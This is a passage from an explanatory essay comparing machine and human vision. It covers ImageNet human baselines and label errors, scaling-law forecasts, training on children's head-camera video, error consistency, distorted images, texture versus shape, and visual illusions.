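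Extrapolating scores means assuming that progress will continue at the pace of the methods that produced them. A forecaster who did this in 2011 would have been too pessimistic, because a better method was about to arrive. A forecaster who extends the fast progress of a successful method can be too optimistic if that method stops improving, as hand-designed features seem to have done around 2011. The scores alone do not show whether a better method is about to arrive or the current one is about to stall.

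### Who the human was

The 5.1% figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who also wrote the 2012 post about the Obama photograph. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the ImageNet test set, at about one a minute. He chose each label from an on-screen list that showed 13 example pictures for every category.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong. By that standard, machines reached human level in 2013. Almost half of this annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list.

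Even for measuring one person's accuracy, 1,500 photographs is a small sample. The 95% margin of error on Karpathy's score is about 1.1 points either way, so the difference between 5.1% and 4.94%, or two to three photographs out of 1,500, means very little.

Russakovsky and colleagues also compared Karpathy's mistakes with GoogLeNet's. About 37% of his errors involved fine distinctions, such as telling apart more than 120 kinds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. Both kinds of error reflect gaps in specialist knowledge or memory more than poor sight. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of Karpathy's. A person who sees a few feathers near someone's hand can guess that the person is holding a quill. Finding the bathroom scale in Karpathy's hallway takes the same kind of inference.

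*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautioned that its 4.94% error rate did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognizing objects in general, and noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Its system made no errors in 113 of the categories but missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. Later accounts often left out the caveat. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* traces a Nature news story about AI beating people at image classification through Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* to the 2015 result.

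### Marking the test again

Allowing five guesses can raise a machine's score without requiring it to see better. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognizes a turtle can name all five and be sure of a correct answer. When only one guess is allowed, a system can be marked wrong for naming the main object in a photograph. One photograph is labeled "picket fence", although the fence is in the background, behind a groom, a suit and a gown. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the official label differs from the object that people consider the main one in nearly a third of photographs with several objects.

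In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues dealt with both problems by allowing one guess but accepting any label that applied. Three of them first reviewed every distinct label that 72 models had proposed for each of about 40,000 photographs, 182,597 in all. Five of them then trained for two months, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories and labelled 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same categories.

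| Accuracy with any valid label accepted | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a design from 2015 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model in 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| The five people (range) | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% | 96.7–99.8% |

Three of the five people beat the best model on ImageNet, five years after machines had supposedly overtaken humans. When the comparison left out living things, all five beat it on both test sets. Most of the people's errors were on living things, and well over a third were on dogs. All ten photographs that all five people got wrong showed a dog or a monkey. The models had more trouble with ordinary objects, such as a cup and a nail, which made up 19 of the 27 photographs that all 72 models got wrong.

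These five people helped write the paper and had studied the categories far more than most people ever would, so their scores show what trained people can do. Three had also seen the test photographs while reviewing labels, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had not seen the photographs, and both still beat the best model on ImageNet, one by 1.8 points and the other by only 0.2.

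The results on ImageNetV2 are more relevant to reliability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built this test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. With the fairer scoring that Shankar and colleagues used, models still lost 5 to 8 points, but no person's score changed by more than one point.

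Recht and colleagues found that improvements on the old test came with even larger improvements on the new one, so the models had learned something general. Karlsson therefore goes too far in taking the drop as evidence that they are good only at recognizing ImageNet's own photographs. Still, the models did worse on new photographs that were about as similar to the old ones as anyone could make them, and everyday scenes vary far more.

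Many of the original labels were also wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues put the share at 0.3%, but they found those errors by inspecting the photographs that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had missed, so they would not have noticed a wrong label that both had included among their five guesses. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) could also have overlooked wrong labels, because its human raters checked only 24,889 of 50,000 photographs. On the rest, the models all agreed with the official label.

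For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators went through all 50,000 photographs in the validation set, the part on which researchers usually report their scores. The team found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show things from more than one category. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The annotators were not experts on species and could see suggestions from models, so the new labels will contain some mistakes too.

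### Saturation, and why the gap keeps coming back

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores then have little room left to rise, and wrong labels account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

The figures from Volkov and colleagues show how odd the last few points can become. Among photographs with a valid category, the original label is right 91.4% of the time. A person who always named something in the photograph could therefore match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, matches them 91.3% of the time, even though 8.6% of its answers are wrong by the corrected labels.

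The published scores imply that EVA-02 repeated the original dataset's wrong label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 photographs that had a wrong label and a valid alternative. It presumably learned these mistakes from its training photographs, whose labels came from a similar process. At this point, a higher score on the original labels could mean only that a system copies more of the mistakes.

Researchers respond to saturation by building harder tests. They pick items that current systems get wrong, or ask for more information about each picture, so a new benchmark usually begins with a wide gap between machines and people. In 2011, well before the original ImageNet task was saturated, the organizers began asking systems to draw a box around the object as well as name it. In 2014 the winning error rate was 25.3% on this task and 6.7% on naming alone, although both tasks used the same photographs.

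In 2013 the organizers added a detection task, in which a system has to find every object from 200 categories and loses points for false alarms. Progress was fast, as it had been with naming. The winning score rose from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. Some of that rise came from extra training data, but one team gained 5.8 points in a year through better methods alone.

ImageNetV2 reopened the gap between models and people without making the task harder. When it launched in 2019, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on ImageNet. In 2020, the best model trailed the best person by 7 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 2 points on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs are mislabelled, but these errors cannot explain the 2020 result, because Shankar and colleagues had checked the labels themselves.

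Extending the trend in one benchmark's scores can only predict when machines will saturate that benchmark. The 2026 tests of basic perception have reopened the gap between machine and human scores, this time with questions that people find easy. The earlier progress was still real, and machines have not become worse at seeing.

A higher ImageNet score also no longer reliably indicates better visual interpretation as a whole. In 2026, EVA-02 scored 91.4% on the corrected labels, while GPT-5.4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, scored only 77.6%. Yet GPT-5.4 can discuss what is happening in a photograph, whereas EVA-02, as Volkov and colleagues tested it, could only choose from 1,000 categories. EVA-02 had the advantage of being trained on exactly those categories. On photographs with one valid category and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%.

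Volkov and colleagues also marked objects that appear only as reflections. On 228 photographs of such objects, EVA-02 was right 93% of the time, slightly above its average. But a system can name a television in a mirror without detecting the mirror, and it would need to detect mirrors to count the people in Karpathy's hallway correctly.

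## How much visual experience a machine needs

A chart of ImageNet scores by year cannot separate the effects of bigger networks, faster chips and better methods. To isolate the effect of network size or the amount of training data, researchers train many versions of a network that differ only in that respect, then extend the resulting curve to untested scales. Some of these experiments use video from head-mounted cameras, which allows a rough comparison with how much a child sees.

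### Scaling laws and their floors

In many such experiments, error falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a floor. The usual formula for this pattern, called a scaling law, appears in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the error, and C is the amount of data, the amount of computing or the number of parameters (the network's weights). L∞ is the error floor. Researchers choose A and α to fit their results, and a larger α means the error falls faster. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found this pattern in ImageNet error, which fell steadily over more than a hundredfold range of computing but was not approaching zero in the largest models.

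Suppose a network has an error of 30%, and a version with ten times as much computing has an error of 20%. The computing needed to reach 10% depends on the floor, which is the error that would remain however much computing was added. If the floor is zero, each tenfold increase multiplies the error by two-thirds, so going from 20% to 10% takes ln(1/2) ÷ ln(2/3), or 1.7 tenfold increases, which is 51 times the computing. If the floor is 8%, only the part of the error above it shrinks. That part fell from 22 points to 12 and must now fall to 2, which takes ln(2/12) ÷ ln(12/22), or almost three tenfold increases.

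| Assumed floor | Error after the next tenfold increase | Extra computing needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 51 times |
| 5% | 14.0% | about 140 times |
| 8% | 14.5% | about 900 times |
| 9% | 14.8% | about 5,100 times |
| 10% | 15.0% | no amount is enough |

All five curves fit both measurements exactly, and their next predictions differ by less than two points. If computing grows tenfold every five years, the network reaches 10% error in 8.5 years with an error floor of zero, in 18.5 years with a floor of 9%, and never with a floor of 10%.

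Training networks of more sizes helps, but the floor is still hard to estimate because it describes scales that nobody has reached. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) notes that such limits are sensitive to the choice of data points and formula, but in its own experiments, moving the floor by 10% barely changed the comparison between two model designs. Scaling laws may therefore be better for choosing between designs than for predicting when a milestone will be reached. Researchers can also fit the curve to their smaller models and check it against their larger ones, as in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), but this tests the curve only up to the largest model.

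### A billion years of video

*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Emin Orhan, New York University, 2021) extrapolates from 1,301 hours (54 days) of video. About half came from cameras worn on the heads of children and adults, and the rest came from films. The networks learned by self-supervised learning, which uses tasks whose answers can be checked against the video itself, without human labels. In one method, temporal classification, the network learns to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from. In the other, DINO, two networks receive differently cropped and recoloured copies of a frame, and one learns to match the other's output.

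Video alone doesn't teach a network the names of ImageNet's categories, so Orhan then trained each network on 13 labelled photographs per category, about 1% of the labels. Karpathy also had 13 examples per category on screen when he took the test. The target was 90% top-5 accuracy, between the scores of ImageNet's two human annotators.

Orhan repeated the experiment with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours. DINO's average accuracy rose from 29.5% with 1.3 hours of video to 43.7% with all 1,301. On the fitted line, accuracy rises about 4.6 points for every tenfold increase in video. At that rate, gaining the remaining 46 points would take ten more tenfold increases, or 1.4 billion years of video.

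| Labels used after the video | Temporal classification, years of video (95% interval) | DINO, years of video (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 (200,000 to 6.7 million) | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
| 2% | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 2.3 million (100,000 to 200 million) |
| All, but training only a final layer | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 1,000 (47 to 300,000) |

These are years of continuous footage, not calendar years, and they depend heavily on details of the experiment. With 1% of the labels, the two methods scored almost the same when trained on all the video, but DINO's estimate is about 1,500 times longer because it scored better with only 1.3 hours of video, which makes its line flatter. Doubling the labels shortens the estimates more than a hundredfold. Orhan considered the bottom row irrelevant to the comparison with people because they did not study a million labelled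 photographs before the test.

Even the intervals understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated assuming a straight line. A scaling law with a floor of zero fits DINO's four averages about as well (both curves come within 0.7 points of every average), but it puts the target more than 10^22 years away. It is reasonable to conclude that more video alone would not bring these particular networks to human level, but the estimated number of years adds little to that conclusion.

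### Twenty thousand hours of video

Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reached a much more optimistic answer by also varying network size and image resolution. Orhan trained 78 models, with between 22 million and 633 million parameters, on between half an hour and 4,971 hours of video, using frames 224 to 476 pixels wide. Most of the footage came from adults' head cameras, and only about a tenth from children's. The training method hid 80% of each frame and had the network fill in the hidden part.

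The fitted formula multiplies three terms:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels per frame. The largest model reached 71.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet after training on 2% of the labels. According to the formula, quadrupling all three quantities would raise this to 93.6%, above the same 90% target. That would take 20,000 hours of video, frames 952 pixels wide and 2.5 billion parameters. Twenty thousand hours is 2.3 years of continuous footage, or about five years of a child's waking life. Orhan roughly estimates that the human brain devotes 100 trillion connections to vision, 40,000 times the network's parameter count.

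The two papers contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. The 2021 networks were small, and small networks gain little from extra video. When Orhan looked only at the smallest 2023 network with the smallest frames, the estimate was again between a million and 100 million years. In the new formula the terms multiply, so a larger network with sharper images gains more from each additional hour. The billion-year figure also comes from a test that allows 1% of the labels, while the 20,000-hour figure comes from one that allows 2%. With 1%, the same quadrupling gives 83.5%, which misses the target.

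The 2023 forecast is easier to believe because it extends each quantity only fourfold, while the 2021 forecast for DINO extended the video about ten-billion-fold. But the 2023 formula doesn't cap accuracy at 100%. Going from double to quadruple the resources adds 10.5 points in the 2% test, and under this formula each further doubling adds at least as much, so the next would give an accuracy of at least 104%. Real gains must shrink somewhere near the target, so 93.6% may well be too high. Orhan tried two other formulas and got broadly similar results, but gave no margins of error for the projections.

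A harder test used distorted pictures, such as silhouettes and sketches, on which people average 72.3%. The largest model scored 39.0% when given the larger set of labels. Multiplying video, parameters and pixels by 25 would raise that to 70.6%, slightly below the human average, and would require 14.2 years of continuous video. A model given only the human participants' practice pictures would reach 45.0% at that scale.

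### Training on what children see

Young children are awake for perhaps 10 to 12 hours a day, so a child has had roughly 7,300 to 8,800 hours of visual experience by age two. Researchers have recorded only a small part of this for any one child. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained a network on 194 hours of video from a camera that one child wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Across nine tests of recognizing and outlining things, it averaged 70% of the score of a network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network.

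The network grouped dogs, vehicles and food separately without labels, but it relied more on backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. A related model that filled in the missing half of a picture could match a dog's colour and rough outline but not draw plausible legs. Orhan and Lake estimated that a realistic amount of experience would be about a hundred times what they had from all three children in the collection, though how much that would help was an open question.

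In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added speech. They trained a dual encoder on 61 hours of recordings from the same child, about 1% of the child's waking time over the period, to match video frames with what people were saying at that moment. Given a word and four frames from the child's surroundings, the model picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned web images, scored only 66.7%. On pictures of objects against a white background, however, the child's model scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The child's model had learned to recognize objects such as balls and cars much better in the child's surroundings than in general.

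More footage from the same child has helped only a little. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used automatic transcription to get about 3.5 times as much training data, and accuracy on the child's own scenes rose to 63.2%. Given CLIP's score, that test left little room for improvement. The white-background pictures left plenty, but models trained on the larger set still got only 36 to 37% right on a slightly different selection of them. Models trained on two other children's recordings scored 30% and 28%.

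The largest collection of this kind is BabyView, which contains 868 hours of video from 31 families. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) found that models performed better when trained on more video, but still worse than models trained on images people had selected, especially in vision.

Two 2026 experiments with BabyView came out very differently. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model to connect BabyView's pictures with its speech, then tested them on common and rare words and on grammar. The models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. The difference is that a caption describes its picture, while parents often talk about things that are not in view. To check this, they attached captions to the wrong photographs.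 The better design still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, and fell to chance only when all of them were. So models can cope with a lot of irrelevant speech, but apparently not as much as a child hears.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, left language out and had much more success. Their network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of the patches from a second frame taken less than half a second later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few patches from the second mostly show how things have moved. Once the network is trained, the researchers can find an object by shifting one small patch of a picture and using the network to predict the result. The pixels predicted to move with the patch belong to the same object.

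Without any labels, the network trained on BabyView judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, using a pair of images taken from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes. It separated objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, and scored close to 100% in most categories of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports something. A version trained on 132 hours from one child, about two weeks of waking life, did nearly as well on most tasks.

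These are impressive results for so little video, but they cover only part of what a toddler can do. The network cannot name anything, and the tests did not cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Its predictions blur when several outcomes are possible. Aw and colleagues compared it mostly with other systems because few suitable tests have human scores, so the results do not establish that it matches a child.

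### More data, or a different way of learning

The case for more data is that fairly generic networks already learn a good deal from a few weeks of video, and their scores keep rising with scale. Lake told Scientific American that current models don't need as much input as they are getting. Existing recordings are also a poor sample of childhood, because they are blurry, leave out touch, and cover a small fraction of the hours. On this view, a large network's failure to match a child proves little, because nobody has yet given one anything like a child's full experience.

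The best evidence against relying on data alone comes from experiments that keep the video the same and change the training. When Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames instead of mostly in the second, their network did much worse. Movement also carries information that separate frames lose. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, found that models trained on moving video recognized objects more accurately and robustly than models trained on the same recordings as still images.

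A machine may need little built-in structure. Aw and colleagues gave their network a particular prediction task and a few fixed procedures for getting answers out of it, but no knowledge of objects. They suggest that evolution could have supplied something similar to infants. Their results support this better than the stronger claim that babies are born with concepts of objects. If so, a child's 8,000 hours are only part of the training, because evolution had already shaped the learner.

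Active exploration is harder to assess. A child turns things over, drops them and looks again, while all these networks learn from recordings. Orhan and Lake point out that the child wearing the camera had already chosen what to look at, so the network benefits from those choices but can't make its own. An active learner might need less data, but none of these experiments tested one. The order of experience is easier to test. According to Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* project, infants' early views change slowly and contain many faces and ceilings, then become faster and more varied once the infants can reach and crawl. Yet Aw and colleagues' network learned about as well from a single pass through one child's video in order of age as from the same video shuffled.

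Some skills may not require natural footage. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) tested whether networks represent the number of things in a picture separately from their proportions. Training on computer-generated patterns separated the two better than self-supervised training on natural photographs.

A machine doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a child to see as well as an adult. Developers can train it on far more video than anyone could watch in a lifetime, and today's multimodal models got their abilities from very large collections of web images and text. The fact that machines learn less efficiently than children is therefore weak evidence for a date late in the 20-to-50-year window. Efficiency matters more in situations that cameras rarely record, such as an unusual accident or the inside of a particular person's home, because a machine has only a few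 examples to learn from. Orhan's 20,000 hours would not show whether a machine could handle those situations, because the target was naming the objects in ImageNet photographs.

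## People and models looking at the same images

In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the number of models that beat people depended on how long people could look and whether they knew the question first. For the full experiment, published in November 2026, the team tested 20 models, and 153 people under four viewing conditions, on 960 questions about pictures. The questions came from ten benchmarks, and the team reduced each one to two possible answers.

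| Time to look | Question first? | People's accuracy | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Unlimited | No | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

Guessing would score 50% on this test. Reading the question before seeing the image added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time, but only 1.8 points when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds. This is probably because 80 milliseconds is long enough for people to take in the gist of a scene but too short for them to move their eyes around it.

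### What a human score leaves out

A model that scores 75% on these questions can be above or below human level, depending on how long the people had to look. Most benchmark papers give too little information to tell which. Kang and colleagues checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks and found that 52 had no human score. Another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Nobody can repeat the original experiments from the papers, though the experiments may have been done carefully.

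Some published human scores also differ greatly from those measured under controlled conditions. V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, has a published human score of 98.95%. When people in the new study saw the question first and had unlimited time, they scored 60.6% on a sample of 96 V* questions. They saw pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in, so many of the details were probably too small to make out. On one V* question, 13 of the 14 models that process picture and question together answered correctly, but no more than two in five people did in any viewing condition. Access to finer detail is an advantage for a machine, but it is weak evidence of how well the machine interprets a scene.

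The number of answer options also affects accuracy. When people answered 192 of the questions with the original two to five options, their accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, and the models' fell by 18 to 26. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same options, showing people the question first, and letting them look at the image for as long as they like. If a question depends on small details, people should also be able to zoom in.

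People's score in the best of the four conditions, 81.0%, is still too low a standard for everyday reliability, because a person who can't identify something across the kitchen can walk over to it. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%. A fairer comparison uses the 518 questions that at least 85% of people got right when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Only two of these questions were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models, so hardly any were hard for models in general. But all eleven models were right on only 261 of them, so individual models still made mistakes on questions that most people found easy.

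The choice of pictures can also create an apparent difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognize the object. At the last step, people's accuracy dropped by 71 points and the machines' by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use visual features that machines lack, but they had picked the steps at which people failed. When a later experiment used the steps at which a neural network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's, which fell only slightly.

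### Measuring shared mistakes

A person and a model can have the same accuracy but get entirely different pictures wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which compares two observers' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. Two observers agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong.

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will on average both be right on 81 pictures and both be wrong on one, so they will agree on 82. Now suppose that they have four mistakes in common. They are both wrong on 4 pictures and both right on 84, so they agree on 88. Error consistency, written κ, is the extra agreement as a share of the most that was possible:

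κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A score of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the score is simple to interpret when both observers are equally accurate. A score of 0.33 would then result if the model copied the person's success or failure on a third of the pictures and performed independently on the rest.

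κ is harder to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If the model gets 98 of the 100 pictures right, it makes only two mistakes. Even if the person also missed both of those pictures, κ would be (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or 0.31. A model can therefore get a low score just because it is more accurate than the person. The measure is also noisy. With 400 pictures, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the typical gap between people and machines. When Klein and colleagues recalculated earlier results with such intervals, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

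In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings and on pictures with altered textures, the networks and people shared few mistakes beyond those expected by chance (κ was close to zero). The networks' mistakes overlapped with each other even more than people's did. CORnet-S, then a leading model of the brain's object recognition areas, made much the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

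The 2026 study found considerably more overlap with people, but it used different questions, so this doesn't establish a trend. The best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the majority answer of a group of people. One person who was shown the question first and given unlimited time reached 0.63 with the majority of the others. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 62 of the 960 questions. A majority of people answered only 28 of those correctly, so more than half of the model's mistakes were on questions that most people also missed.

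### Distorted pictures

Early comparisons of people and models used deliberately altered pictures. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three networks on twelve kinds of alteration, including blur, rotation and random noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 everyday categories. The networks matched people on simple colour changes and did worse on everything else. When the noise was strong, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle.

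Training on distorted pictures helped only with the same distortion. A network trained on photographs speckled with black and white pixels performed at chance on photographs with noise of intermediate brightness values, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

By 2021 the gap in accuracy had largely closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models beat people on most sets. More training data improved accuracy the most. The people again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

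This progress was hard to interpret, because large collections of web images include blurred and noisy ones. A model might have learned to cope with new distortions, or it might have seen these before. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are very rare online. One rebuilds a photograph out of many tiny unrelated pictures, and another covers it with patches from other images. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

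The best models did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. People beat every model on the strongest version of only one distortion, which turns the picture into bent vertical lines. Although the models had become more accurate than people on many of these pictures, their mistakes were no more human-like than those of older models, with κ between models and people still ranging from 0 to 0.4.

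The models of 2026 resemble people more closely on blurred photographs. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave 14 models increasingly blurred photographs and compared the results with those of four people from the 2021 experiments. Blur lowered accuracy about as much in seven of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, as it did in people. The highest κ between a model and people was 0.35, compared with 0.40 between two people. The comparison is rough because it includes only four people, but it suggests that the closest model's mistakes on blurred photographs resemble a person's almost as much as another person's do.

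### Texture, shape and adversarial attacks

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, to find out what networks look for in a picture. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) notes that children also rely on shape more than on colour, texture or size when they learn the names of new things.

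ImageNet seems to have encouraged this reliance on texture, because a network can do well on it without using overall shape. One network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The retrained network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also handled most distortions better, although it had not trained on them.

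The preference for texture appeared to persist in newer models. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), every existing model tested, including multimodal ones, chose shape less often than children aged four to six, who average 88%. A network trained on pictures that imitated the way a child's vision develops reached 83%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4.3 points.

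But a forced choice between two clues doesn't show how much a network depends on either one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. They found that the networks depended mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), and that newer designs and training methods greatly reduced this dependence. If so, the networks did use shape, though the older ones were poor at using an object's overall form.

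Multimodal models also had trouble with unfamiliar shapes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), people recognized both abstract shapes and the outlines of familiar objects nearly perfectly, while models did much better with the familiar ones. This difference is more worrying than the choice between cat and elephant, because an everyday scene can contain a tool or a broken part that the viewer has never seen. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

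Adversarial examples are slightly altered pictures that fool a network. Training on them makes a network more resistant to such attacks, and in the 2021 experiments it also made networks choose shape more often. But the networks with the most adversarial training were also the most vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Geirhos and colleagues also note that an attack designed for one network usually works on others. None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons with human viewers described above tested deliberate attacks, so their good results on blur and odd distortions don't show that newer models can resist such attacks.

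### Pictures that take longer to recognize

Researchers can also measure difficulty by how long people need to look. *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which David Mayo and colleagues at MIT showed people photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose the object from 50 options. The team used more than 200,000 trials to give each picture a minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which people recognized it.

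People recognize most pictures in existing test sets quickly. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on these pictures, but improved less on those that people needed longer to recognize. A rising average score could therefore hide slow progress on the harder pictures. However, Simon Kornblith, a researcher at Anthropic who did not take part in the study, said the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans" on them.

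The 2026 results suggest that the best models have since improved on difficult pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12.5 points higher than people who knew the question and had unlimited time. Kang and colleagues also found that the stronger models' mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had unlimited time. The mistakes of older dual encoders, which process the picture before any question arrives, overlapped more with those of people who had only a glimpse, though much of that similarity comes from lower accuracy. Repeating the MIT experiment with current models would be a better test, since some of the 2026 questions were hard for people only because the details were small.

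Models have similarly improved at describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of image-describing models with people. The older models' descriptions were about as good as the worst human ones for ordinary photographs, but much worse than the worst human ones for complex scenes. Recent multimodal models describe complex scenes about as well as people do. Gemini and GPT models scored the descriptions, and they might give higher scores to those written in a style like their own.

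### Visual illusions

In October 2026, Chen tested three leading models on ten types of visual illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. An earlier experiment had recorded the choices of 256 people, and Chen recreated its images with the same software.

The illusion effect is the error rate when the surroundings are misleading minus the error rate when they help. If people are wrong 40% of the time with misleading fins and 5% of the time with helpful ones, the effect is 35 percentage points. A model with an effect of 7 points would show 20% of the human effect. Chen also asked the models to estimate what percentage of adults would choose each answer.

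| Model | Effect in its own answers, relative to people's | Effect it predicted for people, relative to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

The models predicted fairly well how often illusions mislead people, but the same illusions rarely misled the models themselves. Their predictions were still far from perfect. Two models predicted almost no effect for the Poggendorff illusion, which strongly misleads people. In this illusion, a slanted line that passes behind a bar seems to come out in the wrong place.

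A model can also match people's mistakes for a different reason. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model with downloadable weights, showed a Müller-Lyer effect 99% as large as people's. But only outward-pointing fins produced the effect in the model, whereas fins in either direction mislead people. Moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model apparently counted part of the fins as part of the line, and the result happened to match the human average.

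Instructions can produce human-like answers without changing what a model gets from the picture. When Chen told Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human level, probably because it drew on what it had learned about illusions. Telling models that they had very poor eyesight did not affect their object recognition. They still named 84 to 98% of the objects correctly when the eyesight described would have left people guessing. When Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to answer like someone who had only glimpsed the picture, many answers changed, but they came no closer to those of people who had actually glimpsed it.

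Resistance to illusions is an advantage in a machine meant to measure lines. It is evidence that these models don't see the way people do, but it doesn't prevent them from interpreting everyday scenes reliably.

### Whether different mistakes matter

If a machine is accurate enough, its users may not care whether its few mistakes are like those people make. The results on artificially distorted images support this view, since the best models did as well as the best people or better, even though they often got different images wrong.

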